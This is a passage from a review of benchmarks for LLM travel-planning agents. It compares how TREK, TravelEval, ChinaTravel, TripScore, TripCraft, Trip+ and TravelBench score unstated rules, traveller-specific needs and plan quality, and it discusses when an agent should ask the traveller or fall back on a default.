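The rules in the previous benchmarks are the same for everyone who visits a given place. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also scores needs that depend on who is travelling. It uses 13 personas, such as families with children, elderly travellers and disabled travellers, and a fixed list links each persona to facilities that the plan should provide. A program compares the list with the facilities recorded in the database.

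TREK has 800 tasks, of which 533 have a valid plan. The other 267 are impossible, and the right response is to refuse and give the correct reason. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 did best of 15 agents, producing a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, while the median agent did so for 6.6%.

GPT-5.6 met the traveller's unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed each of the other eight dimensions at least 86.7% of the time. One of those eight checks whether the traveller can get from place to place in time on the same day, which the weakest agent failed in 93.8% of tasks and the strongest in 13.3%. Weaker agents still struggle with physical feasibility, while the best one mainly overlooks what a particular traveller needs. Both kinds of requirement are unstated, and a single commonsense pass rate would hide this difference between agents.

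A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.6's overall score might have been about 85% without the check on unstated needs. Of the 800 tasks, 120 (15%) have no persona. If the share is the same among solvable tasks, GPT-5.6 avoided a failure on unstated needs in about 54% of them. Since 46.2% of its plans were perfect, around 85% of the plans that passed the check on unstated needs also passed everything else. The estimate assumes that failures on unstated needs are unrelated to other failures.

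Qi and colleagues argue that any shortfall comes from the agent, not from strict scoring, because every task has a human-vetted reference answer that gets a perfect score. These answers prove that a perfect score is possible, but not that a sensible person would think of the same facilities without seeing the list. TravelPlanner's human-made plans have the same limitation.

The benchmark's designers originally wrote nineteen rules about which personas couldn't go together. They dropped the rules after an audit found that the supposedly incompatible pairs occurred together in thousands of records and that several rules reflected stereotypes about age or disability. The list of facilities for each persona is also an assumption about what certain people want, so it may be wrong too. A fair test would be to show the requests to people who haven't seen the list and count how often their plans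 satisfy it.

### One rule under several headings

*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) simulates the entire trip, including queues and traffic. A plan can look feasible when each day is checked separately and still start every morning at a hotel far from the first attraction. The benchmark has 1,150 requests and builds on ChinaTravel's data, adding more detail about hotel rooms and prices. None of its 22 metrics, which fall into six groups, counts the plans with no faults, so TravelEval can't show a macro gap like TravelPlanner's.

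Accuracy and compliance are the two groups closest to TravelPlanner's division. Compliance is supposed to cover what the user specified, but it also checks that each visit lasts as long as the sandbox recommends, which the user never mentioned. The number of travellers appears in both groups.

Designers of other benchmarks also disagree about where a rule belongs, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Visiting during opening hours | Staying a suitable length of time | Getting the costs right |
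|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Not scored | Not scored | Program calculates costs for the budget check (hard) |
| ChinaTravel | Environmental | Not among the 25 rules | Environmental |
| DeepPlanning | Commonsense | Commonsense | Commonsense |
| WorldTravel | Hard | Hard | Soft |
| TravelEval | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy |

Moving one difficult rule between groups can change which group agents seem to do worse on, as the placement of the minimum-stay rule probably does in TravelPlanner. Costs matter most here because models often get them wrong. *ChinaTravel* describes agents that notice they have gone over budget and submit the plan anyway. TravelEval measures errors in a plan's cost calculations separately from whether the trip is within budget, which makes it easier to tell a bad calculation from an expensive choice.

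Chen and colleagues also report that as a user's preferences accumulate, agents tend to stay within the budget and neglect the preferences. Oh and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o, which usually satisfied an optional preference and went over budget. Both results can be right, since Oh and colleagues added only one preference at a time, but they make it hard to claim that models generally favour one kind of requirement over another.

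### The results together

The next table gives the percentage of plans that passed every check of each kind. It includes GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 result on TravelPlanner for reference and leaves out TravelEval, which has no comparable rate.

| Benchmark and date | Planner | All unstated rules | All user requirements | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 15.2 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
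| ChinaTravel, 2026 | LLM-Modulo with GPT-4o | 3.2 | 66.2 | 3.2 |
| ChinaTravel, 2026 | Behavior Forest | 80.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| DeepPlanning, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 35.0 to 51.7 | 83.3 | 35.0 |
| WorldTravel, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, text | 32.7 | No macro rate | No macro rate |
| TREK, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 46.3 (personal needs only) | At least 86.7 on each dimension | 46.2 |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. GPT-5.2 has similar scores on DeepPlanning and WorldTravel, but DeepPlanning's 35.0% is the share of plans that passed every check, while WorldTravel's 32.7% covers only the schedule. The agent also had to find its own information in DeepPlanning but was given it in WorldTravel's text version. The ChinaTravel rows use older models than the three rows below them. TREK's 46.3% covers only tasks with a persona. Its other unstated rules, such as travel times, are among the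 dimensions with scores of at least 86.7%.

The best comparisons test one method on two benchmarks. *ChinaTravel* reports that LLM-Modulo with DeepSeek-V3 had a final pass rate of 25.6% on TravelPlanner's validation set but only 2.6% on ChinaTravel's student requests. The checker reported rule violations on both benchmarks, so a lack of information about the rules can't explain the drop.

Detailed timetables are also hard for planners that use no language model for scheduling. TTG, which turns a request into constraints for a solver, solved 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests but only 1.3% of ChinaTravel's student requests. The number of constraints grows with the cube of the number of places, multiplied by the number of time slots. Even after the researchers limited the choice to 22 places and divided each day into hours, a two-day trip needed about 600,000 constraints, and the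 solver found a solution within 15 minutes for only 23% of these trips. The programmers had given the solver every rule it needed, so missing common-sense rules did not cause its failures.

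## Judging plans by the traveller's experience

Some plans that pass every coded rule are still unacceptable to people who know the destination. When travel experts compared pairs of such plans, at least 8% of their votes appear to have rejected both. By comparing plans with real itineraries or asking a language model to play the traveller, other researchers have also found faults that pass rates miss. However, much of what these methods measure depends on who is travelling, so it's harder to say when a plan is wrong.

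### What travel experts choose

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had three language models plan trips for 3,000 requests and removed any plan that broke a format or commonsense rule. This left 1,468 pairs of plans. Three experts from a panel of 203 judged each pair, and each expert was given only destinations they knew. They could choose either plan or answer that neither was satisfactory.

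The published agreement figures limit how often the experts can have chosen "neither". Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.504. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \frac{0.717 - 0.504}{1 - 0.504} \approx 0.43$$

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of votes for each answer. If a share $q$ of votes went to "neither", this sum is smallest when the two plans split the other votes evenly, so

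$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \le 0.43$$

This is true only if $q$ is between about 8% and 59%. The range is wide and assumes that the kappa covers all three answers, but even 8% means that passing the rules wasn't always enough.

All three experts gave the same answer for only 59% of pairs, although the plans had already passed the basic checks. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but some probably reflects differences in taste. Expert raters also judge on someone else's behalf and can only read the plan. They may notice that a day looks too full, but they don't have to follow the schedule themselves.

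Qu and colleagues used these judgments to build a single score for a plan:

$$R = S_{\text{format}} + S_{\text{common}} + w_3 \bar{S}_{\text{soft}} + w_4 \bar{S}_{\text{pref}}$$

A plan that fails a format rule, for example by inventing a hotel, scores −3. One that passes those rules but fails a commonsense rule scores 0. A plan that passes both kinds of rule starts at 2 and gains up to 1 point for general quality, such as sensible pacing and grouping nearby attractions. Meeting the user's preferences adds up to 0.1 points for synthetic requests and up to 1.4 for requests from real users.

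They chose the weights to match the experts' majority verdicts, and the score agreed with those verdicts on 60.75% of pairs not used in the fitting. After allowing for human error, they estimate that this is about 83% of the level a typical expert could reach. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the majority verdict as no more reliable than one expert's opinion. Under the same error model, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one expert. Using the 93% figure lowers the score's estimated accuracy from 69.5% to about 64%.

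Language models did about as well as the formula, or worse. Gemini-2.5-pro agreed with the experts on 58.77% of pairs when it saw both plans, and GPT-4o on 53.27%. When Gemini-2.5-pro scored each plan separately, it often gave both the same score, and it agreed with the experts on 53.05% of pairs with ties included. The models that saw both plans had to choose one, so they could never agree with the experts when the verdict was "neither". The formula could rarely do so either, because it rarely produces a tie.

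### Real itineraries as the standard

*TripTailor* compares plans with nearly 4,000 real itineraries and reports that fewer than 10% of those written by the latest models of 2025 reached human level. Its coded checks of feasibility and rationality are much easier to pass. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with programmed checks, and reports that 97.7% of the system's plans passed all of TripTailor's checks. Together, these results suggest that nearly all of a planner's plans can pass a benchmark's rules while their quality remains in doubt, though the two figures come from different planners and don't show that TriFlow's own plans fell below human level.

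A real itinerary is good evidence that somebody thought a trip was practical and worthwhile, but weaker evidence of what another traveller should do, because a different plan can be just as good.

The ordering score in *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark used earlier to test whether training transfers to new rules, illustrates this problem. Twenty-five graduate students wrote the benchmark's reference plans, spending about half an hour on each. The score counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's list of stops for a day into the student's list, divides that number by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the student's list is the hotel, an aquarium, lunch, a museum and the hotel again. An agent that swaps the aquarium and the museum needs two substitutions in five stops, so it scores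 0.6, although the traveller might not care which comes first.

### Graded measures in TripCraft

The ordering score is one of TripCraft's five graded measures, which are meant to distinguish between plans that pass and fail the same rules. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without a description of what four of these measures reward, such as the usual times for meals. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on seven-day trips.

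| Measure | What earns a high score | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Times and lengths close to those in the students' plans | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Attractions | Visits of the expected length, and a suitable number of them | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Distance | Places close to a public transport stop | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Order | The same sequence of stops as in the student's plan | 0.96 | 0.97 |
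| Persona | Place names similar in meaning to the traveller's preferences | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The meal score comes from a bell-shaped curve fitted to the students' plans. A dinner at an ordinary time scores close to 1, and the score falls gradually as the time or length becomes less usual. The attraction score looks very low partly because it can't get near 1. Its formula multiplies the score for the length of a visit by the probability of that number of visits, and that probability never exceeds about 0.37 with the published settings.

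The other two measures are rough substitutes for what a traveller would notice. The distance score is based on how far each place is from a transport stop, with a place one kilometre away scoring 0.9, so an itinerary could cross the city four times a day and still do well if every place is near a stop. The persona score compares the wording of place names with descriptions such as "relaxation", so a quiet beach with an uninformative name may score badly.

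GPT-4o's meal times improved at every trip length when it had the extra information, which suggests that it could follow ordinary mealtimes more closely once it knew exactly what they were. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that this improvement came with more broken rules, but the evidence for that is mixed. The published percentages for three-day and five-day trips fit samples of 230 requests each. If so, the number of plans that passed every commonsense rule fell from 14 to 12 on three-day trips and from 5 to 2 on five-day trips. The commonsense micro pass rate rose by 2.5 percentage points on three-day trips and fell by 5.3 on five-day trips.

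### The simulated traveller in Trip+

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations about trips in China. The agent sees a profile of the traveller, such as an older person who likes a slow pace, and writes a schedule timed to the minute. It must then revise the plan when the traveller's needs or the weather change.

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the best overall plan quality. It scored 0.95 or more for dates, hotels, party size and budget, and between 0.81 and 0.84 for required restaurants, transport and attractions. It scored only 0.39 for comfort and pace. In the analysis, 99% of its valid plans had some pace-related burden, such as a crowded schedule or too little rest.

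Here, a plan is "valid" if the agent wrote it when a plan was the right response, rather than a question or a report that the trip was impossible. A valid plan can still contain errors. Gemini's average feasibility score was 0.88, so the 99% figure isn't limited to plans that passed every coded rule.

The comfort and pace score also comes from coded rules, not from the simulated traveller. If the traveller wants a relaxed trip, a plan gets full marks only if it has at most three attractions a day, no day longer than ten hours, and a period of rest. Five attractions in one day earn zero on that rule. Other rules cover local journeys and exposure to the weather. Several rules depend on the worst day, so one long travel day can lower the score for an otherwise gentle week. The agent is given the traveller's preference for a relaxed pace but not these thresholds. Chen and colleagues describe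 the scoring levels as coarse design choices that still need calibrating against real travellers.

The simulated traveller produces a separate score, in four steps:

1. A program turns the itinerary into a list of activities, with facts such as how long each one lasts and what it costs.
2. A language model receives this list, the profile and the local conditions, with an instruction to experience the trip as that traveller.
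3. The model gives marks from 1 to 5 for physical comfort, weather and surroundings, schedule, budget, and how well the trip fits the traveller's preferences. It leaves out any heading for which there is no evidence.
4. The program averages the marks, subtracts 1 and divides by 4, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Four models from different companies rate each plan this way, and the final score is the median. Suppose a trip gets 2 each for physical comfort, surroundings and schedule, 4 for preferences and 5 for budget. The average is 3, which becomes a score of 0.5, so low cost and a good match to the traveller's preferences can make up for a tiring trip.

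All 18 models scored between 0.476 and 0.518, with GPT-5.4 the highest. These scores correspond to 2.9 to 3.1 on the original scale, where 3 means acceptable with visible drawbacks. Chen and colleagues call the plans exhausting, which is stronger than these averages suggest. But Gemini scored below 0.5 on physical comfort, schedule and surroundings, and the analysis found fatigue in 97% of its valid plans.

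In validation, the simulated traveller applied its instructions fairly consistently. The four judges ranked the models in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.652. People checked the judges' marks and reasons for 1,825 activities in 50 itineraries and found 93% consistent with the profile, the evidence and the marking scheme. In one of the errors, a judge gave schedule comfort a mark of 2 because an activity began "early", at 09:02.

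None of this tests whether a real person would have been tired. The judges could all be too harsh and still rank the models in the same order, and the people who checked the reasons hadn't taken the trips. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't capture real physical or emotional experience, and call for tests with human travellers. In one such test, people could follow some of these itineraries and rate their tiredness each evening on the same scale.

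### The repeated restaurant

A shared rule is one that nearly everyone would apply without knowing who was travelling. For example, nobody can visit a museum while on a train, and almost everyone wants to get home. Personal preferences vary between travellers, so a plan with six attractions in a day might delight a student but exhaust her grandmother.

The rule against repeating a restaurant doesn't fit neatly into either group. Many travellers probably prefer variety, but someone with a serious allergy may want to return to the one kitchen they trust, and a family may have found only one place where their toddler will eat. More commonly, plenty of people have breakfast in the same place every morning. TravelPlanner's ban, which is based on its developers' consensus about common sense, has no exceptions for these cases.

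The benchmarks treat repetition differently.

| Benchmark | Repeated restaurant | Repeated attraction |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Fails a commonsense rule | Fails a commonsense rule |
| TripCraft | Fails a commonsense rule | Fails a commonsense rule |
| TripScore | Not scored | Lowers the quality score slightly |
| Trip+ | Agent should avoid it unless the user asks for it | No such instruction |

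The instructions in Trip+ deal with the problem best. They tell the agent to leave breakfast out of the schedule and to prefer a new restaurant for each meal unless the user explicitly asks to return to one. In TravelPlanner, a plan that repeated a restaurant would fail even if the user had asked for it.

In TripScore, repeating an attraction lowers a plan's score by at most about 0.07 of a point, because its weight is 0.2 out of a total of 2.8 for general quality. The small weight is weak evidence that the experts didn't mind repetition. Perhaps few of the plans repeated an attraction, in which case the experts had little chance to show whether they minded. The weights are also poorly determined, since agreement with the experts stayed between 58.5% and 61.3% even when the weights changed a lot. Qu and colleagues also don't list 0.2 among the values they tried.

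The students' plans in TripCraft can't settle the question either, because Chaudhuri and colleagues checked them with scripts that enforce the benchmark's rules. A direct test would show travellers two plans that differ only in whether one dinner repeats a restaurant from earlier in the trip. If nearly everyone chose the new restaurant, variety would be a well-founded default. If the choices were divided, or changed when the familiar restaurant was cheaper or closer, it would be better to treat repetition as a preference.

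### Asking the traveller or using a default

An agent that doesn't know what a traveller wants can ask. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TravelBench, which tests this with real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service. GPT-4.1 plays the user and has a profile that the agent can't see, so the agent can learn the preferences in it only by asking.

The benchmark has 500 requests that call for a conversation, 500 that don't, and 100 that the agent can't fulfil. To sort the solvable requests, Cheng and colleagues ran two models three times each on every request. If the models asked a question in all six runs, the request went into the conversation group. If they answered immediately in at least four runs, it went into the second group. Human checkers agreed with the classification for 95% of the requests sampled from the first group and 97% of those sampled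 from the second.

These requests are good evidence that real users often leave out information an assistant needs. But the method finds only the gaps that current models detect. If both models assumed that a traveller wanted a different restaurant every night, the request would count as needing no questions.

Models differ widely in how well they handle these conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82.8 out of 100 on the requests that needed questions and 83.3 on the others, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.7 and 76.9. The two groups contain different requests, so DeepSeek-R1's drop doesn't only reflect how well it asks questions, but DeepSeek-V3.2's results show that the first group isn't always harder.

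Another language model, Gemini-3-Flash-preview, marks the conversations on reasoning, use of information, presentation and interaction. For interaction, it rewards useful questions and penalises unnecessary ones. Its marks differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.52 on a five-point scale, close to the 0.48 between the human raters. This supports using it to judge the quality of a conversation. However, TravelBench doesn't separately mark how well the final answer fits the hidden profile, or test the same agent on the same request without letting it ask questions, so it can't show how much asking improves a trip.

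Defaults are useful partly because a traveller who had to confirm that she wanted a bed, a way home and a different museum each day would soon give up. Under the instructions in Trip+, the agent should plan by default and ask only when it can't proceed, for example when the user says "change the restaurant" without saying which meal. It must not ask about details it can settle itself, such as which of several suitable hotels to book.

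Agents can also make mistakes when a request needs clarification. In the Trip+ conversations designed to test this, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview chose the right kind of response only 77% of the time at the ambiguous turn. After the user resolved the ambiguity, its revised plans met only 72% of the new requirements. Agents can also fail to satisfy a preference they know about. In Trip+, they could see that a traveller wanted a relaxed pace, but Gemini still scored 0.39 on comfort and pace.

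GPT-4o's meal times in TripCraft improved when it received typical times and durations. An agent might likewise pace a trip better if it asked travellers how many sights they want to see in a day, rather than whether they like to take things slowly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A weakness of defaults is that they suit the typical traveller, and somebody has to decide what is typical. TREK's fixed list of facilities for each kind of traveller has the same weakness. The fitted weights in TripScore suggest that individual wishes matter more when they are real. Meeting preferences that the researchers attached at random to synthetic requests can add only 0.1 to a plan's score, while meeting a real user's request can add 1.4. These weights are as uncertain as the one for repeated attractions, but the difference is plausible, since someone who asks for a Harry Potter trail will care a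 lot about getting one.

Whether an agent should use a default or ask the traveller probably depends on how likely the default is to be wrong and how hard the mistake is to undo. A traveller can swap a restaurant in a few seconds after seeing the plan, so variety is a reasonable default for restaurants. A booked hotel at the top of a hill is harder to change, so it makes more sense to ask about walking limits before booking.
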